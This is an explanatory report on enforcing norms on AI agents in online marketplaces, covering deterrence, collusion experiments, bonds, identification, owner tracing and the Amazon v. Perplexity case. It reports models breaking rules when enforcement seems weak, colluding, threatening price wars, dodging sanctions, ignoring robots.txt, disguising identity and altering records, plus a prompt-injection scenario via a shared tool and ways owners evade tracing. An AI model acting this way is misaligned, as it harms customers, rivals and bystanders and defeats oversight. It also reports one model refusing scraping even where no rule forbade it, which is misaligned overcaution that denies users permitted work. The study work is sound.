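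Large, rare fines save the host money on checking but shift the cost onto honest sellers. Suppose the host checks less, catches only one campaign in twenty and raises the fine to £2,000 to compensate. Violators face the same expected penalty as before, but if the chance of a wrongful fine is still 1%, each compliant seller now loses £20 a week on average.

Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because a seller that may be fined anyway has less to gain by complying. If w is the chance of a fine for a compliant seller, the condition becomes:

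(p − w) × F > g

With p at 20% and w at 1%, the fine has to exceed about £526 instead of £500. If w rises to 10%, the fine has to exceed £1,000.

These averages understate the problem for a small shop. If it sells 40 kettles a week at £5 profit each, one wrongful fine equals two and a half weeks' profit. The host can reduce the harm by refunding the fine with interest if new evidence clears the shop.

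### Where the calculation fails for language models

Okamoto and colleagues tested the theory on 12 language models, each acting as a purchasing assistant for a company that had told it to save money. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 for an order of toner, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The instructions said that a regulation required certified suppliers. They ran each case 25 times per model.

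When the instructions mentioned no penalty, 10 of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time. The researchers then added that audits were random, getting caught was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

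Becker's calculation predicts the drop, since nobody should pay $2,400 more to avoid a small chance of a $2,400 fine. But it wrongly predicts that the models would buy from the cheapest supplier when there is no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness. The parents apparently treated the fine as a price for extra care. The models may have done something similar, but they had also read in the added text that enforcement was weak, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

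*Law in Silico* (2025) seems at first to contradict this, because the crime rate in its simulated society fell steadily as the stated punishment grew. But crime rose sharply when the agents were told that people rarely got into trouble. Both experiments suggest that telling agents about weak enforcement is worse than telling them nothing, and that a serious, likely penalty works.

A marketplace host owes its sellers a published list of sanctions, so it can't keep the fines secret. It can still ask deployers to give agents the norm as a plain command, without the size of the fine or the odds of detection. Publishing the sanctions it imposes, which helps agents learn the norms, can also deter violations. When Okamoto and colleagues told models that a similar company had been fined, compliance in the small-fine case rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash.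 (These tests used a softer wording of the regulation, which explains the low starting points.)

An ordinary deadline can make these measures ineffective. With the softer wording and the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the user said the order was urgent. A shop could unintentionally cause the same effect by telling its agent to clear its stock by Friday.

Agents may also fail to connect a loss with its cause. Yang and colleagues gave their simulated merchants a short note whenever their reputation score fell, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to consider what might have reduced them. Merchants that received these notes made far fewer false claims than merchants whose score never fell. Just stating the reputation rule in the instructions did not produce the same self-correction. A host should therefore tell the agent exactly what it did and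 what it lost, for example "Your messages to 10,000 people who had not opted in cost your shop £500."

### Punishment by other agents

Instead of punishing sellers itself, the host could leave it to their peers, who could refuse to trade with an offender or pay to lower its ranking. Economists study this kind of punishment with public goods games. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents, all running on the same model, play one for 15 rounds. Each round went as follows:

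1. Each agent joins either a group that allows rewards and punishments or a group that doesn't.
2. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot.
3. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members.
4. In the group with sanctions, each agent receives another 20 tokens to keep or spend. A token spent on punishment takes three from the target, and a token spent on a reward gives the target one.

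If all seven agents join the same group, each gets back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributes, so an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15. The other six could wipe out this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which would cost the offender 18 tokens in total. But each of them would do better to leave the punishing to the others. This second-order free-rider problem arises whenever punishment benefits everyone but costs the punisher something.

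| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

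The last three models in the table, which reason step by step before they answer, contributed less than the others. The explanation from OpenAI's o1-mini was that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. It also chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish it, 72% of the time. This is a reason for hosts to make accepting sanctions a condition of entry.

The results are not enough to conclude that reasoning makes models selfish. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never gave five tokens or less. The models also differ in other ways, all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers could afford only one run of o1-preview. The results also don't show that peer punishment works among agents, because the most cooperative models hardly used it. They used rewards more often, and rewards would do little to stop a seller that profits from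 cheating.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared peer and central punishment in the same market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered goods for 200 rounds, and any of them could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51 onwards, the researchers gradually added 16 programs that always cheated. They scored each arrangement by the total benefit to the original agents:

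| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out trades for agents that ask it to | 1,556 |
| A central program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| No formal rules | 1,209 |
| Victims file complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

Ng and Shen blame free-riding for the poor result of peer punishment. Free-riding could explain why punishment failed to help, but not why the agents did so much worse than with no rules. They were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, scoring 189 against 318, before any cheats were added. Perhaps they wasted resources punishing one another, or traded less for fear of being punished. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the ranking could change if the experiment were repeated.

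Peers may also punish the wrong agents. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported that people in some cities paid to punish players who had contributed more than the punishers did.

Competing sellers can use peer punishment against those who treat customers best, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it threatened price wars against rivals that undercut a cartel. Sellers can also retaliate, so a single mistaken punishment can start a feud. Ng and Shen's agents punished anonymously, which makes retaliation harder but also lets an agent punish a rival for no good reason without being held accountable.

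Language models seem more likely to propose central punishment than peer punishment when they write the rules. In 30 runs described in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussing which rules to adopt never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another. They left every penalty to the system or an overseer. I think central punishment is the right choice for a marketplace. Sellers can report violations, with escalating penalties for false reports, while the host decides on the punishment and bears its cost.

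### Central punishment in a Cournot market

The collusion experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tests central punishment in a market where cheating is quite profitable. In a Cournot market, named after the economist who described it in 1838, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In the earlier study that the researchers set out to replicate, the price of each product was:

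price = 100 − total output / 2

Two firms can each make two products, one for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, they sell about 73 units of each product at about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, they sell 60 units of each at $70, and each firm earns $1,800. Dividing the market brings each firm about $356 more per round, while buyers pay more per unit and get fewer units.

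The firms could not talk to each other. A program without a language model checked their public output figures for signs of such a division. A firm first received a warning. Repeated violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, followed by a suspension of, for example, five rounds. A firm that stopped colluding could earn credits that reduced its fines, which gave it a reason to stop rather than hide the collusion.

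The deterrence calculation applies here too. For a firm earning $1,800, a 35% fine is $630, so the expected fine exceeds the $356 gain only if the program imposes it in more than 56% of rounds. The program needs to impose a 100% fine in only about 20% of rounds.

The full system cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. It also lowered average collusion from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and the average fell for all six combinations of models. A written ban without sanctions sometimes increased collusion. Two firms running on GPT-5 Mini averaged 2.9 without any rules and 3.6 with the ban.

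Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the runs, so the threat of sanctions alone rarely prevented collusion. Mostly, the firms began to collude and the sanctions then curbed it. A host that copies this system should expect to issue sanctions often and budget for the appeals.

The main weakness is that the program punished much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. Their total profit fell by about 16%, which fits with more competition, but fines caused some of the drop. The experiment also had only two firms, and a host with 1,000 sellers would find it much harder to tell who was colluding with whom.

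### Repair

Even perfectly set fines do nothing for the people harmed by a host's sellers if the host keeps the money. In the kettle shop's case, the host would collect £500 and the strangers would get nothing for the roughly 28 hours they lost between them. The host would also profit from the violations it is supposed to prevent, which is a bad incentive.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how other fields understand accountability. One common description has three phases: someone gives an account of what they did, another party questions it, and that party then reaches a judgement. The judgement can lead to a sanction, but also to redress, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again.

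An agent's explanation can change who owes compensation. Suppose the kettle agent explains that the host's consent record listed everyone as "opted in" that morning. If the log confirms this, the host is at fault and should compensate the strangers. Such explanations need checking, because models can make up reasons and some agents have altered their records.

Redress means putting things right as far as possible. If a seller misquoted a reviewer, the seller should correct the listing and the host should send the correction to everyone who viewed it. If a rival lost its listing because of a false claim, the host should restore the listing to its former place in the search results. These steps take little effort, and the reviewer would probably value the correction more than money.

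Compensation covers harm that redress can't undo. A rival that lost two days' sales should receive the lost profit. Paying each stranger 3.3p for ten seconds of their time makes no sense if the transfer costs more than that, so the host could credit people who have accounts and spend the rest on making it easier for everyone to refuse messages. The fine could pay for this. If the host catches only one campaign in five, the £1,667 fine based on harm would cover the harm from all five, but a £500 fine wouldn't.

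Paying victims gives people a reason to invent complaints. To deter this, Ng and Shen's complaint system charged a filing fee of one unit of benefit and a further fine of two if the complaint failed. A successful victim received three units, the value to it of one unit of the promised goods, so after the fee it was still worse off than if its partner had delivered. Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk of a fine explain why agents seldom complained. A marketplace should let bystanders complain for free and check their evidence before it pays them.

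The deployer has to guarantee that the agent won't repeat the violation, since the agent's own promise is worth little if its software stays the same. Before ending a suspension, the host could give the agent a list of 100 test recipients, 50 of whom have opted out, and check that it messages none of those 50. If the deployer uses the same software for eighty shops, one repair protects the customers of all eighty.

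Some harm cannot be repaired. No payment can make Ana's medical details private again, so here the host should spend its money on blocking the leak. Blocking a leak need not stop an agent from finishing its task. In the confidential-file tests by Abdullah X, the guard that checked the file's original permission blocked the agent in 51 runs, and in 44 of them the agent went on to finish the task in a permitted way.

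When money can repair the harm, the host should pay the victim first and then recover the money from the shop. Otherwise, a bystander with a small loss has to seek payment from an unfamiliar company, perhaps in court. If the shop has already closed its account and left, the host bears the loss, which gives it a good reason to ask shops for a bond when they enter.

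## Enforcing rules on agents nobody has vetted

A shop pays a fine only if paying costs less than walking away. Suppose the marketplace lets anyone open a seller account for £10, and the kettle shop's ratings and search ranking are worth £40 to it. If the host fines the shop £500 for advertising to strangers, the shop can abandon the account and open another, which costs it £50 in all. The penalty it faces is therefore:

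real penalty = the smaller of (the fine) and (cost of a new account + value of the old reputation)

A fine of £5,000 deters a shop no better than one of £50 if the shop can't be made to pay more than £50. If the host catches one campaign in five, the shop's expected fine is £10 on a campaign that earns it £100. Better detection alone would not deter the shop, because it would still make £50 per campaign if it were caught every time.

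The host may not know who owns an account, so it can't tell whether the kettle seller that arrived on Tuesday is the one it removed on Monday. One owner can also run many agents at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on MoltBook, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Per-account rationing and reputation scores for reporters both do little against an owner with fifty accounts.

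Some shops don't need a new account after removal because they can sell on another site. They lose only the difference in earnings, so a shop that earns £200 a week here and could earn £180 there loses £20 a week. However high the entry fee, the host can't see the emails that the kettle agent sends from an outside account.

### What cheap names cost everyone

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a community loses when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player's payoff is:

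| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can look up the past actions taken under a name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

If players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round, and nobody gains by cheating deliberately. But if players can freely take new names, a cheat can return as a newcomer and the others will cooperate with it again. The players could all stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

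What does work is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who are allowed to cheat it some of the time. A player with a good record then has something to lose by changing names. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than this. The average payoff per round is close to:

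1 − α / (2 − α)

With permanent names, the average would be close to 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, free names lower it to about 0.95, a loss of 5%. If a fifth leave, the loss is 11%. Distrust of newcomers therefore does little harm where members stay for years, but much more where most of them soon move on.

Friedman and Resnick write that a new buyer on eBay might have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller sent the goods, and a new seller might have to accept lower prices. The marketplace could likewise rank new sellers lower or hold their payments for a month. Having to wait probably deters software less than people, though, because an owner can leave fifty agents answering questions politely for three months and pay only for running them.

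### Entry bonds

A bond is money that a seller deposits on entry and forfeits if its agent breaks a norm. If the host holds £500 from the kettle shop, it can collect a £500 fine even if the shop leaves. The shop's expected loss rises from £10 to £100, which equals its gain from the campaign. The fine must be slightly higher to deter the shop, and it can go up to £550 before the shop would do better to abandon the account.

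This works only if the bond is large enough for the harm an agent can do. A £500 bond covers 10,000 messages that each make a penny of profit. If the agent could send 100,000 equally profitable messages before anyone checked, the host would need £5,000. It could instead limit each seller to 20 messages for every £1 it holds, until it has checked them. It should also keep the money for a few months after a seller leaves, because some complaints arrive late.

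The deposit shuts out honest people. It ties up two and a half weeks' profit for a small kettle shop, but ten years' profit for someone who makes £50 a year selling a few restored kettles. The marketplace's 980 compliant sellers would have to lock up £490,000 in total so that the host could restrain 20 violators.

Friedman and Resnick make the same objection to entry fees. In their example, the rich players value each unit of money a hundredth as much as the poor ones do, so a fee high enough to deter the rich from misbehaving keeps the poor out. They add that a bond, unlike a fee, needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. The marketplace has such an authority, but forfeited bonds, like fines, should go to the people harmed, not the host.

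A host can exclude fewer sellers by letting them build up the bond from their sales. It would hold back the first £500 of a new shop's takings and raise the shop's message limit as that sum grows. The seller of restored kettles could then start trading without a deposit, but she could not message many people at first.

### Published rules that software can read

Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994 to list which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Nothing forces a visitor to read the file. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes robots.txt as a statement of preference that site owners are trying to use as a licensing system.

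Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt file on one of their university's websites every two weeks and observed how bots responded. On average, bots left the requested 30 seconds between pages 62% of the time, kept to the one section they were allowed to visit 31% of the time, and obeyed a ban on the whole site 26% of the time. The first figure overstates compliance, because a slow bot leaves 30 seconds between pages whether or not it follows the rule. Some bots never opened the file, and others seem to have pretended to be a search engine that the rules exempted.

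OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for something, obeyed the complete ban every time in that study. By autumn 2026 it had apparently stopped reading the rules. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, logged requests to two test sites and never saw it ask for robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page. Anthropic's equivalent read the file before almost every visit. xAI's did not, and identified itself as an ordinary web browser. Because both test sites allowed all bots, the logs show which companies' bots read the rules but can't show which would break them.

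Chen and colleagues also found that no service waited after a server returned a "try again later" response. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, and its traffic came from more than a thousand networks, so a host that limited requests from each internet address would barely slow it down.

Agents that can choose their own actions do not reliably obey such rules either. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents by asking them to scrape (automatically copy) the front pages of 1,626 popular sites that forbid it. Given only the request, five agents almost never refrained, and Grok 4.20 refrained 11% of the time. The researchers also tried pasting the site's rules into the prompt, which a host can't do with a stranger's agent. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then complied on more than 70% of sites, while Qwen3 Max stayed at about 3%.

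When the prompt told the agents to ignore the rules, Claude refused on nearly every site, including 98.5% of those that had no rule against scraping. Four of the others nearly always went ahead. The test is strict because it counts fetching a single page as a violation. Newer models may behave differently. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 forbade scraping only in their written terms, so an agent could obey every robots.txt file and still break the rules of most sites. Hosts should put the same rule in both their terms and their robots.txt file.

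Robots.txt is also weak because it covers which pages a bot may fetch but not what it may do there. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file that also gives guidelines for actions and points agents to interfaces built for software. The marketplace could use one to let agents read every listing but open only one chat per seller. The agent's browser software can block forbidden pages automatically, but only if the deployer installs a version that reads the file. Some companies will not cooperate. According to *terms.txt*, the network company Cloudflare documented in 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler.

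### Signed requests and agent identifiers

A visitor's name on the web is whatever its software claims. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth replaces the claim with a digital signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key.
3. The host checks the signature against the published key.

Nobody without the secret key can produce the signature, so a rival can't pose as the kettle agent and get it into trouble. But the shop can make a new pair of keys whenever it likes, so a signature alone is another pseudonym that is easy to replace. The host still needs dues or a bond to make an old key worth keeping. And if the company that supplies the agent's browser signs for all its customers, the host can't block the kettle shop without blocking all the others.

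An identifier tied to the owner would solve more of the problem, because the host could see that fifty sellers belong to one firm. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled when it began issuing free security certificates to websites. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and agents that people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer.

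Cancelling a credential is also hard, because the issuer can't notify everyone who might check it. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. Registries that record how agents have behaved can be manipulated if they compile their scores from agents' reports about one another, because an owner with fifty accounts can have them all praise each other.

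Identification has progressed furthest in payments. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. When an agent buys something, the shop and the banks can see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. Banks already know who their customers are, so nobody had to build a new system for checking identities.

### Tracing an agent through its model vendor

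None of this helps Ana if an unidentified agent emails her from an outside account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose to find the owner through the company that hosts the agent's model, which they call the vendor. An authorised body, such as the marketplace's abuse team, would do the following:

1. It gets Ana's permission to answer the email and includes a made-up order number in the reply.
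2. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the number ends up in the vendor's logs next to the customer's account.
3. The team sends the number and the time to each vendor.
4. The vendors search the sessions that were active around then, and the one with a match finds the account.

The vendor can warn or suspend its customer without telling the team who the customer is, and the team never sees anyone else's logs. In July 2026, a channel like this might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents had broken in.

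The method recovered every code that Chocron and colleagues planted in conversations. On web pages, its success depended on where the code was placed, because agents often strip or summarise a page before the model reads it. Even when another model had processed the page first, the best-placed visible codes got through more than 60% of the time.

A hostile owner can defeat codes by having a program rephrase everything the agent receives. The researchers therefore also tested traits that survive rephrasing, such as the mood of a caller or the layout of a page. The team secretly picks five traits from a longer list and writes them into its message, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain at least three or four of them:

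| Setting | Traits needed | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found when the owner knows the list and rewrites those traits | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

Rewriting messages in conversations marked with nine traits doubled their length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers, yet the vendor still found 85% of the agents. An owner who instead discarded every suspicious message would, at one strict setting, also discard 84% of ordinary conversations.

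False matches are a bigger obstacle. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 wrong accounts along with the right one. A second test with new traits would leave two or three wrong accounts if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, since some people's conversations naturally show many of the traits. The researchers intend the result as a ranked list for a person to review. A vendor should not suspend anyone over a single trait match, although a match on a random code is much stronger evidence.

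These were laboratory tests on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises. In the last two settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The method also identifies only an account, which the owner may have opened with a stolen card. If the owner runs the model on his own computer, there is no vendor to ask.

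The remedies depend on different people and fail in different ways:

| Remedy | Who must cooperate | How a hostile deployer gets round it | If the model is self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Deployer and host | Pays up when the gain is larger | Still works, because it binds the money |
| robots.txt or manifest | Deployer | Ignores the file | No vendor can build in obedience |
| Signed requests | Deployer or vendor, and host | Leaves requests unsigned or changes keys | Works if the owner chooses to sign |
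| Identifier tied to an owner | Issuer, deployer and host | Borrows or buys somebody else's identity | Usually nobody has issued one |
| Owner tracing | Vendor and an authorised body | Rewrites what the agent reads, or uses a false name | Does not work |

Only the bond restrains a hostile owner who runs his own model, and it works only inside the marketplace. The other measures don't affect him unless the host gives unsigned or unidentified agents fewer rights than the rest.

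### What hosts do now

English Wikipedia has vetted bots for many years. Someone who wants to run a bot describes its task to a group of volunteers, who usually ask for a short trial before they approve it. The bot edits from its own labelled account, and administrators can block it if it goes wrong. An unapproved AI agent that makes ten well-written edits a day is hard to spot, unlike a bot that makes thousands an hour. Vetting also takes time. At two hours per seller, the marketplace's host would need 2,000 hours to vet all 1,000 sellers, about a year's work for one person.

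Among open-source projects, Gentoo Linux banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and Matplotlib requires human involvement. Neither project can reliably tell how somebody produced a piece of code, so these rules mainly bind people who are honest about it. In early 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. This affects anonymous senders as much as known ones because it removes the reward rather than relying on a penalty. It also means that people who find real flaws no longer get paid.

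On MoltBook, owners have claimed their agents by posting a code from a social media account, but those accounts are also easy to create. If the platform can't find the owners, terms that hold them responsible for everything their agents do add little.

Other hosts keep agents out altogether. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that a large network company's default settings now block suspected agents from any page with advertising on a new site. It also cites research which found that agents browse in recognisably different ways from people, but that puzzles meant to stop agents do not reliably work. A marketplace that blocked all agents would lose the sellers it exists to serve, and some agents would still get in by posing as people.

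### What identification costs

People often have good reasons to hide who they are. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and members of support groups for people with AIDS. In the marketplace, a woman who sells kettles from home after leaving a violent partner would not want her name in a public register of agents. Requiring official documents also excludes people who have none.

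One proposed compromise is called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks a seller's real identity and then certifies one pseudonym for her without seeing it. This is like signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks the name on the outside and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The seller later shows the signed letter to the marketplace, which learns that she has only one such pseudonym but not who she is. She should wait a while before using the pseudonym, or the intermediary could guess from the timing that it is hers.

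In their model, this gives nearly full cooperation without entry fees or dues. It would work less well for firms, since an owner can register a new company. Desperate people might also sell their identifiers. And it makes mistakes worse, because a seller that the host wrongly bans can't start again. A host that uses such identifiers therefore needs a good appeals process and bans that expire.

The benefit of identification depends on what an agent can do. An agent that only reads public listings can do little harm and needs no identification. An agent that can message thousands of people should have an owner whom the host can find. Sellers give up little privacy by identifying themselves to the host if it keeps the records private, since it already needs their bank details to pay them.

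### Gaps that no single host can close

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish open environments from those where the participants have agreed on shared rules. A host that asks for bonds and identification moves its marketplace towards having shared rules, but its sellers' agents still use email, software tools and other sites that the host doesn't control. For open environments, they advise deployers to treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile and to limit how fast their own agents can act and spend.

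Hosts could share reputation records. If ten marketplaces pooled theirs, a shop banned from one could not simply move to the next. The report warns that a shared system would have to resist both fake identities and language models' tendency to give praise too much weight when they summarise what others have said. It found no system in use that does both.

Pooling bans would also spread mistakes. Suppose each of ten marketplaces wrongly bans 1% of its honest sellers in a year, independently of the others. If every marketplace also enforces the others' bans, an honest seller's chance of losing access to all ten that year is nearly 10%. Hosts should therefore share the evidence and each decide for themselves whether to ban.

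Problems can also spread through tools that many agents use. Suppose sellers on several marketplaces get exchange rates from the same free service, and an attacker adds hidden instructions to its answers. Some agents obey the instructions, and others pass them on in their summaries. Within hours, agents at dozens of firms that have never dealt with each other could be leaking customer data. The host can disconnect its own sellers from the service, but it can't make anyone else do so, and it can't see how far the instructions have spread.

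Stock exchanges have rules for halting trading when prices fall too fast. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent across agent platforms. No standards body has brought the operators together to create one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other people's agents over a false alarm.

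## What the law adds

The kettle shop accepted the marketplace's terms when it joined, so the host can fine it, keep its bond or expel it. If the kettle agent breaks into the server of a bystander who never agreed to those terms, expelling the shop doesn't repair the damage. But the bystander can sue, and a court can order the shop to pay her even after it has left the marketplace.

The host can make this easier for her by adding a clause to its contract with sellers allowing any outsider harmed by a violation to claim compensation directly from the seller. Without such a clause, she depends on the general law. English law has allowed these clauses since 1999, and American courts generally enforce them if the contract was clearly meant to benefit the outsider.

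### What a victim has to prove

Most of the law she can use is older than AI agents. There are five main routes:

| Route | What she must prove | If no human intended the act |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a kind of loss the law compensates | She must still find a careless choice by a person or company |
| Product liability | A defective product injured her or damaged her property | Intent doesn't matter, but courts may not count software as a product |
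| Agency law | Someone working for the defendant wronged her in the course of that work | Fails if the "someone" is software |
| Computer-access law | The defendant intentionally entered a computer without permission, usually causing at least $5,000 of loss in the US | Usually fails |
| Consumer protection | A business practice was deceptive or unfair and, in many private suits, cost her money | Intent is often unnecessary, but a bystander may have lost no money |

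Negligence is the most flexible of these. A shop that lets its agent log in anywhere and never checks what it does may well be careless. The larger obstacle to a claim is that courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but seldom for lost time or money alone. The 10,000 strangers who each lost ten seconds to the kettle agent's messages therefore have no claim worth bringing.

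A product liability claim would usually be against the software's developer. American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

Despite its name, agency law is of limited use when an AI agent causes harm. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless accident even if it chose and trained the driver well. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. If software does the driver's job and makes the same mistake, the victim may have to prove that the company itself was careless. Agency law still helps the victim if a person made the mistake, such as an employee who set up the agent wrongly.

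Consumer protection law suits small, widespread harms best. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a small harm to many people as a substantial injury, so it could in principle act on the strangers' 28 lost hours. The strangers cannot sue under that law themselves. The host's opt-in norm is stricter than American law on marketing emails, which generally lets businesses email people without their consent until they opt out. European Union law usually requires consent first.

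The product reviewer misquoted in a listing would more likely sue for defamation. In the US, a private person generally has to show that the defendant was at least careless about whether a damaging statement was true. US law also largely protects the host from suits over what its sellers write, so she would have to sue the seller.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The table assumes that the victim knows whose act to complain about. The main dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity* was whose act it was. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon. According to the National Law Review, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser itself communicates with Amazon.

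Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering customers' private accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

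Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users have given that company their passwords. A company that continues after a letter telling it to stop breaks the law. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had done so and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept its agent out of Amazon's store during the case. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold on 17 March, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

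At oral argument in the appeal, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He thought much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, another judge, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August 2026, the court overturned the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously applied the Act to AI agents. The judges reasoned as follows:

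1. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
2. To access a computer is to enter it.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not entry.
4. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

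The judges added that the Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts should read unclear wording in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an assistant. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The judges kept the ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's acts in other ways, including under tort law, which covers negligence. They also did not decide whether different facts might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself.

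On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out and left the August ruling in place.

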